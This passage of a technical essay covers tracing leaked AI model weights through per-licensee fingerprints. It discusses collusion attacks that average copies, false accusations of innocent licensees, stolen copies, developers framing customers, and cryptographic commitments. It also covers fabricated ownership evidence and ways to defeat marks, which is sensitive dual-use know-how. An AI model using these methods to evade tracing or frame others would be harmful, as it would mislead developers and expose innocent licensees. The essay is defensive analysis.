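Some of the largest figures are of little use for judging the risk to innocent licensees. For example, when all 100 licensees in a pool collude, there is no innocent licensee to accuse.

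With the default code, the largest coalition from which the developer always caught at least one member fell from 30 to 5 as the pool grew from 100 to 10,000. With eight positions, it fell from 8 to 0, so with the pool at 10,000 the developer could not always catch even one member of a pair. All five language models gave the same results, so the limits seem to come from the codewords rather than from errors in reading them.

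A larger pool causes trouble because different groups of licensees can produce the same weights by averaging their copies. Suppose codewords have two positions, and one pair of licensees holds 01 and 10 while another holds 00 and 11. In both pairs, one member has a 0 and the other has a 1 at each position, so averaging either pair's copies produces exactly the same weights. The developer could not tell from the file which pair made it.

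Such coincidences become rarer with longer codewords and more common with more licensees. With eight positions and four equally common symbols, two unrelated pairs have about a 2 in 100 million chance of leaving the same file. A pool of 1,000 licensees contains about 500,000 pairs, so a given pair has on average 0.01 matches. A pool of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, which raises the average to one. Liu and colleagues use unequal symbol probabilities, which make matches more common. With sixteen positions, a match for any given pair is very unlikely even among 10,000 licensees, but larger coalitions far outnumber pairs.

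Liu and colleagues point out that the developer can identify every coalition of a given size only if there are at least as many possible files as coalitions of that size. With eight positions, three colluders can produce 25.6 billion different combinations of symbol counts. A pool of 10,000 licensees contains about 167 billion groups of three, so many groups must produce the same file as another group.

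Two different pairs of licensees that produce the same file never share a member, because the other two licensees would then need identical codewords. If the developer named either pair, it might accuse two innocent companies, so it abstains, as Liu and colleagues' policy requires.

They do not report how often it did so, or whether any failed trace named an innocent licensee. The zeros in the table therefore show that the developer sometimes failed to catch a pair, but they do not measure the rate of false accusations. The tests also cover only averages that nobody altered afterwards. With five colluders, the possible fractions are one-fifth apart, so damage that shifts a reading by more than one-tenth could change the developer's count. The wrong count might then fit a coalition that includes an innocent licensee, as with the older code.

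### Marks in the model's answers

BlackCATT simulates collusion during training to make the marking assumption closer to true. The developer averages each copy with several others, one at a time, and adjusts that copy so that the merged model gives each trigger image a label that one of the two copies gives it. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested this on two image-classification networks, usually with 20 recipients and 250 triggers.

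They set the permitted probability of a false accusation at one in a million and saw no false accusations. That setting is too strict to reveal much about the true error rate, so they loosened it to one in ten. With one or two colluders, they still saw no false accusations. With five, the trace named an innocent recipient in 1.0% of tests with 20 recipients, 4.2% with 40 and 1.0% with 60.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also queried 250 unmarked, independently trained models, using the codebook for 60 recipients. They wrongly traced 8.4% of the models to at least one recipient. They compare this rate with the permitted 10%, but that limit applies to each recipient, not to the whole codebook. If matches are independent, the measured rate corresponds to about 0.15% per recipient. The threshold was therefore much stricter than its nominal setting, which helped protect innocent recipients.

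The risk to innocent recipients was greater when the developer made the possible labels almost equally common. In certain cases, the trace then repeatedly identified the same innocent recipients as colluders. This happened mainly with one of the networks, after colluders had merged their copies, deleted many of the parameters and retrained the result. The retrained model had lost most of the mark and behaved like an ordinary classifier again. The recipients accused were presumably those whose assigned labels happened to match this behavior. Such errors are worse than random ones because the same recipient could be accused each time someone processes a stolen model in this way. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore used more uneven label probabilities in their main tests.

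The random assignment of key-response pairs that Nasery and colleagues propose for language models has a different weakness. In the earlier example with 2,048 copies and as many pairs, each copy learns about a quarter of the pairs, and the trace always names the highest scorer. Suppose that a merged model keeps only the pairs that all the colluders' copies had learned:

| Colluders | Pairs that survive, on average | What happens to innocent recipients |
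|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | The highest innocent score is usually 15 or 16, well below the colluders' 29 |
| 4 | 7 | There is about a 10% chance that at least one innocent recipient ties with the colluders |
| 5 | About 2 | About 120 innocent recipients tie with the colluders |

With five colluders, a developer that broke the tie at random would accuse an innocent recipient about 96% of the time. Real mergers may preserve some pairs that only one or two colluders had, which would make the colluders easier to identify. Requiring a minimum score before accusing anyone would protect the innocent recipients either way, but the developer would then often name nobody.

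### Attempts to frame someone

In most of these experiments, colluders tried to hide themselves, and any innocent recipient was named by accident. Karim and colleagues ran two tests that were closer to deliberate framing. In one, they copied a victim's public mark, which identifies a station as a contributor to the shared model. The copy matched perfectly, but the trace did not accuse the victim in any of ten trials. The trace relies on the secret codeword, which the attacker did not know.

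ZK-Trace also gives each station a private key. In a dispute, a station can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the key without revealing it. All ten genuine proofs passed and all the forgeries failed. A valid proof establishes who is making a claim, but it cannot clear an accused station, because a real leaker would hold a valid key too.

In the other test, Karim and colleagues altered the word read from a merged copy, pushing it towards the symbols that most of the colluders held. None of the 400 trials produced a false accusation, and the changes made the colluders easier to catch. But the simulated colluders did not target a particular innocent station, and the researchers edited the word directly instead of changing the network's weights to produce it.

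No tests by Karim and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, or Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues included colluders who had obtained a victim's secret codeword, or who could repeatedly submit altered copies and see whom the trace accused. In either case, the leaked copy would no longer be independent of innocent recipients' codewords.

The false-accusation counts also come from small image classifiers. PPMoE's tests used language models with up to about 30 billion parameters, but the collusion results include only the sizes of the coalitions traced. In all the tests, researchers played the recipients. Real recipients would choose whom to collude with, and might adapt their copies to different data and hardware before a leak.

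Karim and colleagues ran the only experiment that imitated differences in hardware, changing the simulated signal strength and noise at each navigation station. They report that tracing still succeeded in all 100 trials, but that its ability to name only the leaker fell towards chance. If every trial still ended in an accusation, many accusations must have included an innocent station, but Karim and colleagues do not report how many.

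## When a recipient's copy has been stolen

Suppose a trace contains none of the errors described so far. The developer reads every symbol in the leaked file correctly, its codebook is accurate, and no coalition took part. The codeword belongs to licensee 212. The developer knows that the file descends from the copy it made for that company, but not who released it.

The mark is complete before delivery, and copying a file does not change it. The licensee's chief executive, a system administrator and a burglar would therefore all hold the same weights, and the trace would give the same result whichever of them released the file.

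A better code cannot help the developer determine whether a licensee leaked its copy or had it stolen. Longer codewords and stricter thresholds help distinguish licensee 212's copy from licensee 213's, but the escaped copy is licensee 212's in either case. The calculated limits on false accusations do not help either, because they assume that an innocent recipient's codeword is independent of the leaked copy, and a stolen copy carries the victim's own codeword.

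Karim and colleagues claim only that their mark identifies the recipient enrolled for the issued copy, and they treat access by unauthorised parties as a separate concern. Liu and colleagues consider an adversary who may be a thief, but they still expect the mark to identify "the responsible licensee". When a copy has been stolen, that description is correct only if "responsible" means answerable for the copy, and whether the licensee is answerable depends on the licence, not the mark.

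### Five leaks with the same mark

The same file could reach a public website in at least five ways:

| What happened | Who acted | Who may have been careless | Who may be blameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensee's management released the file | The licensee | Nobody, since the breach was deliberate | Staff who took no part |
| One employee released it against orders | The employee | The licensee, if too many people could reach the file | The licensee, if its controls were sound |
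| A contractor or cloud host released it | The contractor or host | The licensee, if it chose or supervised the firm badly | The licensee, if it took reasonable care |
| An outsider stole and released it | The thief | The licensee or its host, if security was poor | Both, if the attack would have beaten reasonable defences |
| A rival stole and released it to have the licensee blamed | The rival | The licensee or its host, if security was poor | The licensee, which the rival meant to harm |

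Anyone in the table could compress the file or train it further before releasing it. But if the licensee had trained its copy on its own documents, and the leaked file shows the effects of that training, someone took the file after the training. That narrows down when the file was taken and which machines it could have come from, but does not identify the person who took it.

The Mistral leak belongs in the second row if Mistral was right to blame a customer's employee. The model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, under the name Miqu. VentureBeat reports that users at first suspected that Mistral had covertly leaked its own model, or that a rogue employee or customer had leaked it. When Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak, he said the copy had a watermark and that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

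Even if each customer's copy had a different watermark, Mistral could have used it to identify only the customer. Mistral needed other evidence, such as an admission or the customer's own investigation, to learn that an employee was responsible. According to The Decoder, Mensch described the model as an old one built on Meta's Llama 2. A customer's staff might well guard such a model less carefully than a current product, but its watermark would be just as easy to read.

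### The film traced to an executive

Film studios have long sent individually marked discs, known as screeners, to awards voters and critics. In December 2015 a piracy group called Hive-CM8 used a screener to release *The Hateful Eight* before it reached cinemas. According to TorrentFreak's *FBI Investigates Hollywood Ties to Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener*, a watermark linked the disc to Andrew Kosove, co-chief executive of the production company Alcon Entertainment. An office assistant had reportedly signed for it. Kosove said he had never seen the disc, and TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive* adds that he did not know it had been delivered.

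The watermark led investigators to one disc, but it could have leaked in several ways. *Hateful Eight Pirated From The Inside, Widely Available* suggests that someone inside a film company got hold of the screener, and reports that FBI agents were visiting Alcon to find out who had handled it. CinemaBlend's *Read The Apology A Major Movie Pirate Sent To Quentin Tarantino* guesses that someone intercepted the delivery. The assistant's signature makes theft on the way to the building less likely, but the disc could still have been stolen from a desk or post room afterwards.

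TorrentFreak's *Hive-CM8 Apologizes For Leaking Hateful Eight DVD Screener* reports that the piracy group denied rumours of a hack and said it had bought its copies from "a guy on the street". An anonymous piracy group is an unreliable source, and even if its story is true, the copies could equally have come from a dishonest employee, a courier or a burglar.

Business Insider's *The leak of Quentin Tarantino's latest movie has been traced back* stressed that there was no evidence Kosove was involved, but by then news sites around the world had linked him to the leak. A licensee could suffer similar damage if a developer announced the result of a trace before anyone had worked out how the file leaked.

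### A subscriber who was not the infringer

An American court considered a comparable gap in a case about another film, *The Cobbler*. The copyright owner, Cobbler Nevada, traced several unauthorised downloads to an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The subscriber, Gonzales, ran an adult foster care home in Oregon. Cobbler Nevada pursued him even after speaking to him and concluding that he was not the likely infringer, according to *IP Address Subscriber Isn’t Liable for Copyright Infringement by Users*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

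In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the claim. According to Justia's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the court reasoned that identifying the subscriber solves "only part of the puzzle", because several people and devices can share one connection. A plaintiff must allege something more before a court can reasonably infer that the subscriber infringed. Gonzales was not liable for other people's downloads either, because merely failing to police a connection does not amount to encouraging infringement. The court also let stand an order that Cobbler Nevada pay his legal fees.

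The comparison with model weights is imperfect because a licensee can restrict its model files to a few administrators, whereas residents and visitors in a care home may all use its internet connection. A mark is therefore stronger evidence against a licensee than an IP address is against a subscriber. The ruling also concerns what a plaintiff must allege to bring a case, not what it must prove at trial, and the law firm Vondran Legal notes that some district courts elsewhere have declined to follow it. But the court's basic objection applies to marks too, since an identifier assigned to one party does not show which of the people with access committed the act.

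### How files leave the organisations that hold them

Recent thefts show why the last four rows of the table matter. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 24 October intruders reached the company's development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them. In November, Fireworks disclosed that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

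Fireworks has not reported that anyone published those models. But if a licensee had stored its marked copy on the development machines and the intruders had released it, the trace would have led to the licensee, even though the break-in began at a company that the licensee had not hired and may never have heard of. Greig describes the attackers as financially motivated, and Fireworks links its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals resell access to other companies' language models. Such thieves could release a marked copy without knowing whose mark it carries.

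Employees can take files with less effort. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those.

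A judge later acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. The judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Google did not lock him out of its network until late 2023. In another dispute, OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

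These employees took documents, which are far smaller than a large model's weights, but weights are also small enough to carry. Liu and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters, runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its weights would fit on an ordinary portable drive.

A case at the British supermarket chain Morrisons comes closest to the fifth row of the table. In November 2013 an employee, Andrew Skelton, copied the payroll data onto a USB stick. He later put it online and sent it to newspapers, posing as a member of the public who had found it, according to the New Law Journal (2020). Proops and Paines (2020) explain that he wanted to harm Morrisons in revenge for a minor disciplinary matter. The law firm Haynes Boone adds that he tried to frame a colleague by using the colleague's username and date of birth to create a false e-mail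 account.

Unlike Skelton, who had to fabricate evidence against his colleague, a rival could frame a licensee by stealing and leaking its marked copy, because the developer's own mark would identify the licensee as the source. The rival would not have to understand the mark or know where it was, so keeping the codebook secret would not protect the licensee. A frameproof code would not help either, because it is meant to stop others from assembling the licensee's codeword, and the rival would already have it.

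### Marks for sites and employees

A developer can narrow the search by giving a licensee several copies with different marks, such as one for each data centre. If 1,000 licensees have 20 sites each, the codebook grows to 20,000 codewords. Keeping the risk for the whole codebook to at most 1 in 1,000 then takes 135 bits instead of 111, by the earlier formula for random bits with a 75% threshold. In PPMoE, making the extra copies would also take little work.

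But the extra marks create a new danger. An intruder who gets into a company's network may steal copies from several sites and mix them. Suppose the developer uses the 614-position Tardos code designed for three colluders, and an intruder combines copies from all 20 sites. Each site's codeword would score about 20 on average, against a threshold of about 144 for a codebook of this size, so the developer would probably identify nobody. If the 20 copies had been identical, the intruder would have had nothing to mix, and the company's codeword would have scored about 391.

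The developer can prevent this by dividing each codeword into two parts. The first part identifies the company and is the same in all its copies, and the second identifies the site. Under the marking assumption, a thief who mixes copies from one company cannot change the first part, but may still hide which site the copies came from. The developer needs room in the model for both parts, and the licensee has to keep each copy at its assigned site. If engineers in Paris borrow the Madrid copy and it leaks from there, the leaked copy will carry Madrid's mark.

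Separate marks for employees can help trace a leak to a person only if employees have their own copies of the weights. Most employees who use a model never handle its files, and the administrators of a server usually share one copy. An employee who does have a copy can have it stolen by a colleague or intruder, so the uncertainty about whether the company leaked the weights becomes uncertainty about whether the employee did. The mark on the *Hateful Eight* disc, for example, led to a named executive, who said that he had never touched the disc.

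### Logs, protected hardware and theft reports

Unlike the mark, access logs record which account opened or copied a file, and when. If they show a break-in from an unfamiliar network a week before the leak, the licensee has good evidence that someone stole its copy. A log with no sign of a break-in is weaker evidence against the licensee, because intruders often use genuine credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes such a case at Uber, which had built a cloud environment for Fireworks. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts.

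A log also shows which account or badge was used, but not who used it. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. An investigator who relied on the badge records would have wrongly concluded that he was at the office. The licensee also usually keeps its own logs, so managers who leaked the model could delete the incriminating entries, as could an intruder with administrator access. Immediately sending each entry to an independent company would make later tampering harder, but would not reveal who was using a stolen password.

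Protected hardware is meant to prevent usable copies from leaking. Some processors can keep a model encrypted except inside a sealed area of the chip, and release the key only to approved software. An administrator who copied the file from disk would get an encrypted file they couldn't use. This helps most against the second and third kinds of leak in the table, since employees and cloud hosts can often reach a disk but cannot easily open a chip.

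Hardware protection does not remove the problem. Liu and colleagues list memory extraction among the risks of running models on customers' hardware, and someone who defeated the protection would obtain the same marked weights. A licensee that wants to adapt or compress its model may also need a readable copy on a development machine, and intruders reached development machines in the second Fireworks attack. Protection could even make matters worse for an innocent licensee if the developer believes the hardware is unbreakable, because the developer might conclude that nobody could have stolen the file and so management must have released it.

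When a licensee promptly reports a break-in, the developer can record the codeword in that licensee's copy as compromised, issue a replacement with a new codeword, and require the licensee to delete the old copy. If the old copy later appears online, the theft can plausibly explain the leak, but it cannot explain a leak of the replacement.

A theft report made before the leak is more persuasive than one made after an accusation, but it is not proof. A licensee that planned to leak its copy could report a made-up break-in first. After a real theft, a dishonest employee could release an undeleted copy and let the thief take the blame.

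Victims may also be slow to learn what they have lost. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks said in its first notice, in October, that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, but confirmed in a November update that intruders had reached some of both. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, says that Fireworks told it about the incident on 2 November, and only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Even a conscientious licensee in Notion's position could not have reported the theft of a model in October.

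### Making the licensee answer for its copy

A developer can avoid having to prove who released the file by including a custody clause in its licence. Under this clause, the licensee promises to keep its copy safe and pays if the copy is leaked, whoever was responsible. The developer then has to show only that the leaked file is the licensee's copy and that it left the licensee's care.

Without a custody clause, a licensee might owe nothing for someone else's act. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold Gonzales liable for failing to police his internet connection. In the Morrisons case, more than 5,500 employees sought damages after a fellow employee, Skelton, leaked their data. The lower courts held that Morrisons was not directly liable for the leak but was vicariously liable, meaning it had to answer for its employee's wrongdoing. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overturned the finding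 of vicarious liability because Skelton had been pursuing a personal vendetta. Neither claim rested on a contractual promise to keep a file safe, so neither ruling settles whether a court would enforce a custody clause.

There is a good case for the clause. The licensee chooses its staff and cloud hosts, decides who can reach the file and can insure itself against theft. The developer controls none of this and usually cannot see it. Without the clause, a licensee that deliberately leaked its copy could always blame an unknown hacker, and the mark would not deter leaks.

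But a clause this strict treats all five leaks alike, so a licensee that met every security requirement and had its copy stolen by a skilled intruder would pay as much as one that sold the file. The clause would also reward the rival in the fifth row, whose theft would now force the victim to make a large payment as well as damage its reputation.

It would also discourage licensees from reporting thefts. Suppose that a licensee must pay $10 million if its copy escapes, and that it discovers a theft nobody else knows about. If it reports the theft, it pays the $10 million. If it keeps quiet, and there is a 30% chance that the copy will surface and the developer will trace it, the expected cost is only $3 million. Let L be the normal payment, q the chance of a later trace and P an extra penalty for concealing a known theft. A licensee that cares only about money will report the theft if the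 payment after a prompt report, R, satisfies

R < q(L + P)

With an extra penalty of $10 million, R must be below $6 million. The calculation assumes the developer could prove the concealment, which may be difficult. It also leaves out harm to the licensee's reputation, which gives the licensee another reason to stay silent.

A clause could reduce the payment for a licensee that promptly reports a theft and shows that it followed agreed security rules. This would be more balanced than waiving the payment for every licensee that reports promptly, which would let a dishonest licensee leak its copy, report a theft and pay nothing. The reporting deadline should run from the day the licensee learns of the theft, not the day it happened, or companies in Notion's position would pay for their supplier's delay. The clause could also cap the payment at a sum the licensee can insure.

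Even under the strictest clause, the developer should word its claim carefully. An honest company can lose a breach of contract case for failing to keep the model safe, but a claim that it leaked the model alleges a deliberate act and needs evidence from outside the file. Both claims assume that the file came from the licensee's systems and not from the developer's own store.

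## The developer's power to frame a recipient

A licensee accused of a leak can reply that the developer had the same file. If the developer made licensee 212's copy, the developer or anyone inside it could have released that copy, and the leaked file would carry the same mark whoever released it. Lei, Yu and colleagues (2004), writing about multimedia, call this the customer's right problem in *An efficient and anonymous buyer-seller watermarking protocol*. *Collusion-resistant and privacy-preserving P2P multimedia distribution based on recombined fingerprinting* (2017) describes how a seller could release a buyer's copy and then accuse that buyer of redistributing it.

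Fingerprinting is symmetric if the developer can produce each recipient's exact marked copy. ZK-Trace is symmetric, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot tell whether the recipient or the server that issued the copy leaked it. They assume that the server follows the protocol, although it may study any data it holds. Their limit on false accusations does not protect a recipient whose copy the server leaks, just as it does not protect a licensee whose copy is stolen.

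### Four dangers

The developer might frame a licensee deliberately, to escape a contract or to collect damages. It could do this without making the model public. Developers may buy suspect files on the grey market, so a dishonest one could present the licensee's copy and say that it came from a dealer. The licensee should therefore ask who found the file, and whether anyone independent of the developer saw it in the dealer's possession.

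A dishonest employee could act without the developer's knowledge. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe insiders as a substantial risk because people with privileged access to the weights could easily take the whole model. An employee who wants to sell a model has a reason to take a marked copy, even without a grudge against any licensee. If licensee 212's copy appeared online, suspicion would fall on that licensee, whereas a leak of the unmarked base weights would point to the developer's staff, since nobody else should have them.

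An outsider could also steal a licensee's marked copy from the developer's store. Many thieves would prefer the unmarked weights, but some might find only a marked copy, perhaps on the server licensees download from, and others might choose one to mislead investigators. A break-in at the developer could expose every licensee's copy, not just one as a break-in at a licensee would. If the developer doesn't know that the copy was stolen from its own store, it may in good faith accuse the licensee whose mark the copy carries.

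Finally, the developer could rewrite the codebook after a leak. Suppose licensee 640, the developer's largest customer, leaks its copy, and the developer would rather blame licensee 212. The developer could swap the two licensees' codewords in the codebook. An honest expert who repeats the trace would then also identify licensee 212, whose copy never left its servers.

### Why deleting the copies is not enough

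Even if a developer deletes each marked PPMoE copy after delivery, someone with the base weights, the packages of weight changes and the codebook could remake it, because assembling a copy involves no random step. Liu, Shin and Wang report that assembly takes 0.6 seconds for OLMoE and 3.2 seconds for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a desktop computer's processor. At these speeds, remaking the copies of all 1,000 licensees would take between ten minutes and an hour.

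To rule out framing a recipient, the developer would have to destroy something it needs for tracing. It needs the codebook to identify anyone and the base weights to compare with a suspect file. If it destroyed the packages after issuing the last copy, it could still read marks from the router's choices, but no longer from the weights or through queries.

Even then, an insider who knew the triggers and the designated experts could train new packages. The original training took 1.3 hours for OLMoE and 2.1 hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a single graphics processor. A copy built from new packages would probably differ from the licensee's in its exact weights, but its router should still reveal the same codeword.

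### What a dated commitment prevents

A developer can protect licensees from a rewritten codebook with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left with a witness. It combines the codebook B with a long random number r and computes

c = H(B, r)

H is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short string. Before delivering any copies, the developer publishes c and has an independent service date it. After a leak, the developer gives the codebook B and r to a judge, who recomputes c and compares it with the published value. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different codebook that produces the same c, so a match shows that the codebook has not changed since that date.

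The random number keeps the codebook secret until then. This matters most if the developer commits to each licensee's entry separately. Without the random number, a rival could hash each of PPMoE's 4.3 billion possible codewords until it found the victim's.

ZK-Trace uses a separate commitment for each station, covering its public and secret codewords and its public credential data. A judge holds the information needed to open each commitment. Karim and colleagues point out that the commitments prevent the tracer from substituting a different codeword, but that a tracer who knows the original can embed it again.

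The federated learning scheme in *Merkle-Sign* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) also allows the server to frame a participant. Before sending a participant its copy, the server signs and broadcasts a dated hash covering the marks in that copy. It computes this hash with a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. A developer could use one tree for a codebook of 1,000 licensees, and later prove a single entry by revealing it with about ten other hashes. In *Merkle-Sign*, however, only the server knows the key that distinguishes each participant's copy. The broadcast prevents the server from changing the key later, but the server could put the same key into another copy and leak that.

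The commitment also has to cover the method of reading the mark. In ZK-Trace's weight mark, each bit is the sign of a weighted sum, so reversing the signs of the weightings reverses the bit. A developer that could choose the weightings after a leak could read any codeword it wanted from almost any file. The licence should also specify which commitment counts, because the developer could otherwise publish commitments to several codebooks and open whichever one suited it.

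A commitment also doesn't show that the developer delivered the right copy. A developer planning to frame licensee 212 could send licensee 640 a copy with licensee 212's codeword, and a clerk could do the same by accident. Karim and colleagues say that proving which copy a recipient was issued would take a signed delivery receipt and an authenticated setup. If the receipt included a hash of the delivered file, licensee 212 could later produce the matching file and have an expert read its mark.

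| Action | Does a dated commitment to the codebook prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The developer swaps two codewords after a leak | Yes |
| The developer changes the reading method or threshold after a leak | Only if the commitment covers them |
| The developer delivers a copy with another licensee's codeword | No, but a signed receipt could expose it |
| The developer, an employee or a thief releases the licensee's true copy | No |
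| Someone remakes the licensee's copy and releases it | No |

In the last two cases, the leaked file matches the committed codebook perfectly. The commitment may even hurt the innocent licensee, because a judge who has confirmed that the codebook is genuine may find the accusation more convincing.

### Dishonest claims of ownership

Several researchers have studied dishonest accusers in disputes over who owns a model. A framed licensee's dispute is different, because the licensee accepts that the developer owns the model and denies only having leaked it. Still, this research shows how much protection hashes and dates provide.

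Russinovich and colleagues designed Chain & Hash to stop a claimant from inventing evidence after seeing a model's answers. The owner writes ten secret questions and a list of 256 possible responses. The owner then hashes each question together with the full lists of questions and responses, and the last byte of the result determines the response the model must learn. Changing one question therefore changes the required responses to all of them. The owner can claim a suspect model if at least two of its ten answers match the required responses. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance that an unrelated model passes at about 4.5 in 100,000.

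The hash stops a claimant from choosing the responses directly, but not from trying many lists of questions. Suppose the claimant finds ten questions that an unrelated model already answers with phrases on the list of possible responses, such as "Sure". Each answer then has a 1 in 256 chance of being the required one, and at least two of the ten will be correct in about one attempt in 1,500. Slightly rewording one question creates a new attempt, and a computer can make thousands of attempts almost instantly. To prevent this, the claimant must commit to its questions before the suspect model appears.

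Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims in favor of whoever can show a valid fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model. That rule can't protect a framed licensee, because the developer had the marked copy first.

Evidence with an early date can also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest accuser commits to its evidence before the victim's model exists. The accuser subtly alters images so that several of its own models misclassify them. Other models often make the same mistakes, so the accuser can register the images, wait for somebody else to train a model, and present the shared mistakes as proof of copying.

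They tested this attack on six ownership schemes, setting the threshold midway between the typical scores of independent and copied models. It succeeded against all six, including in claims on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, which they had no inside knowledge of. Creating the images took less than 20 minutes once the accuser's own models were ready. *FIT-Print* (2025) also finds that existing fingerprinting methods are vulnerable to an accuser who registers a fingerprint early and uses it to claim models registered later.

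A developer could use a similar trick to frame a recipient. If it gave licensee 212 triggers that nearly every copy answers in the same way, many leaked copies would appear to match that licensee. A commitment wouldn't prevent this, because it would only preserve the dishonest choice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge could test the accuser's evidence on independent models and reject the claim if it implicates them all. When the evidence is used to trace a leak, the judge should also test licensee 212's triggers on other licensees' copies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the judge should generate the test inputs. For marks added during training, the judge would then have to take part every time an owner deploys a model, even if no dispute ever arises.

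### Dividing access to the marks

The developer can make framing harder by dividing access among its staff. One team could keep the packages and another the codebook, so that making a licensee's copy would require both. Someone with only the base weights and packages could build a copy with any codeword, but wouldn't know which codewords the developer had issued. With 1,000 licensees and equally common symbols, a random PPMoE codeword would exactly match an issued one about once in 4.3 million attempts.

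The team that assembles copies still has to receive the codewords. The developer could label each order with a number instead of the licensee's name, so that an employee on this team could not choose a particular victim. But if the employee leaked a copy, the trace would still lead to an innocent licensee. Split custody also does not protect licensees from the developer's management, which can order both teams to cooperate.

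Using an independent company as the marking agent would address that weakness. The agent would draw the codewords, assemble the copies, deliver them directly to the licensees and run any later trace, so the developer would never hold the codebook or a finished copy. But the developer would have to give the agent its unmarked weights, which someone could then steal from the agent. The agent's employees could also leak a marked copy, and an agent that depends on the developer for its income might help it frame someone. Licensees would have more reason to trust an agent that they helped choose and could audit.

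Logging access is cheaper. The developer can record every use of the codebook and every copy it assembles, and immediately send each entry to an outside company. If the log shows that someone assembled licensee 212's copy a second time, a week before the leak, the licensee has a strong defence. The absence of such an entry is weaker evidence against the licensee, because someone who had taken the base weights, packages and codebook could assemble the copy on a private computer, and the log would record at most the original access to those files.

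### Reputation and contract as deterrents

A developer accused of framing a licensee will probably reply that it would be foolish to take the risk, because its customers would leave if they found out and its contracts could make it liable for heavy damages. This is a good argument if the developer is large. Suppose it could collect $10 million by framing a licensee but would lose $1 billion in business if exposed. Framing would then lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above 1%. The argument is weaker for a company close to bankruptcy, or one that stands to gain much more from ruining a competitor.

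It is weaker still for a dishonest employee, who may be paid for the leak while the employer bears most of the reputational damage. The mark also lowers the employee's risk by directing investigators to a licensee. Concern for its reputation gives the developer a reason to screen staff and restrict access, but after a leak it also gives the developer a reason to prefer the explanation that a customer was responsible.

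A thief has no reputation or contract with the licensees. The licence can require the developer to pay for leaks from its own store, but the licensee would then have to prove where the file came from, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's systems. A fairer licence would require the developer to let an independent examiner inspect its logs and delivery records before accusing a licensee, though the examiner might still find no trace of a skilled intruder. In protocols such as *Lime* (2014), the sender does not learn the recipient's mark, so the developer would never have a finished copy for an employee or intruder to take.

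## Asymmetric fingerprinting

In 1996 the cryptographers Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed asymmetric fingerprinting, a way to sell a marked file that only the buyer sees. According to their abstract in Sirene's *Online Abstracts 1996*, a seller that later finds this file can work out whose copy it was and prove it to third parties. For model weights, the seller is the developer and the buyer is a licensee. In another paper that year, Pfitzmann explained that such evidence is better because the provider could not have produced it alone.

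### What a scheme contains

Pfitzmann and Waidner, in *Anonymous Fingerprinting*, define a version that also hides buyers' identities. Without the extra steps for anonymity, a scheme has four parts:

1. Key generation. The licensee creates a private key for signing documents and a public key that serves as its identity.
2. Marking. The developer and the licensee run a joint protocol, using an agreed text that describes the deal. The licensee receives its copy and the developer receives a record of the purchase.
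3. Identification. The developer compares a leaked file with the original and with its purchase records. It obtains a licensee's identity, the text of the deal and a string that serves as proof.
4. Dispute. An arbiter examines the proof and finds the licensee guilty or not guilty.

The developer should be able to identify a colluder and win the dispute if the coalition is no larger than the scheme allows. Larger coalitions may escape, but they should not be able to trick an honest developer into an accusation that the arbiter rejects.

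The guarantee for an innocent licensee holds against a coalition of any size. If the licensee follows the protocol and keeps its copy secret, no honest arbiter should find it guilty, even if the developer and every other licensee collude against it. A leak of one model also cannot incriminate the licensee over a different deal. Pfitzmann and Waidner refuse to weaken this guarantee because they consider a wrongful finding of guilt much worse than lost revenue.

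### Embedding a secret that the developer cannot see

*Efficient Anonymous Fingerprinting with Group Signatures* (Camenisch, 2000) outlines the basic construction. Licensee 212 picks a random secret, say 128 bits long, and gives the developer a signed commitment to it. The commitment is the same kind of sealed envelope that a developer can use to fix its codebook, but here the licensee seals it.

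The two companies then run a secure two-party computation, which lets them compute a result together without showing each other their data. The developer provides the unmarked weights and the licensee provides its secret. Only the licensee receives the result, a copy of the model with the secret embedded in it.

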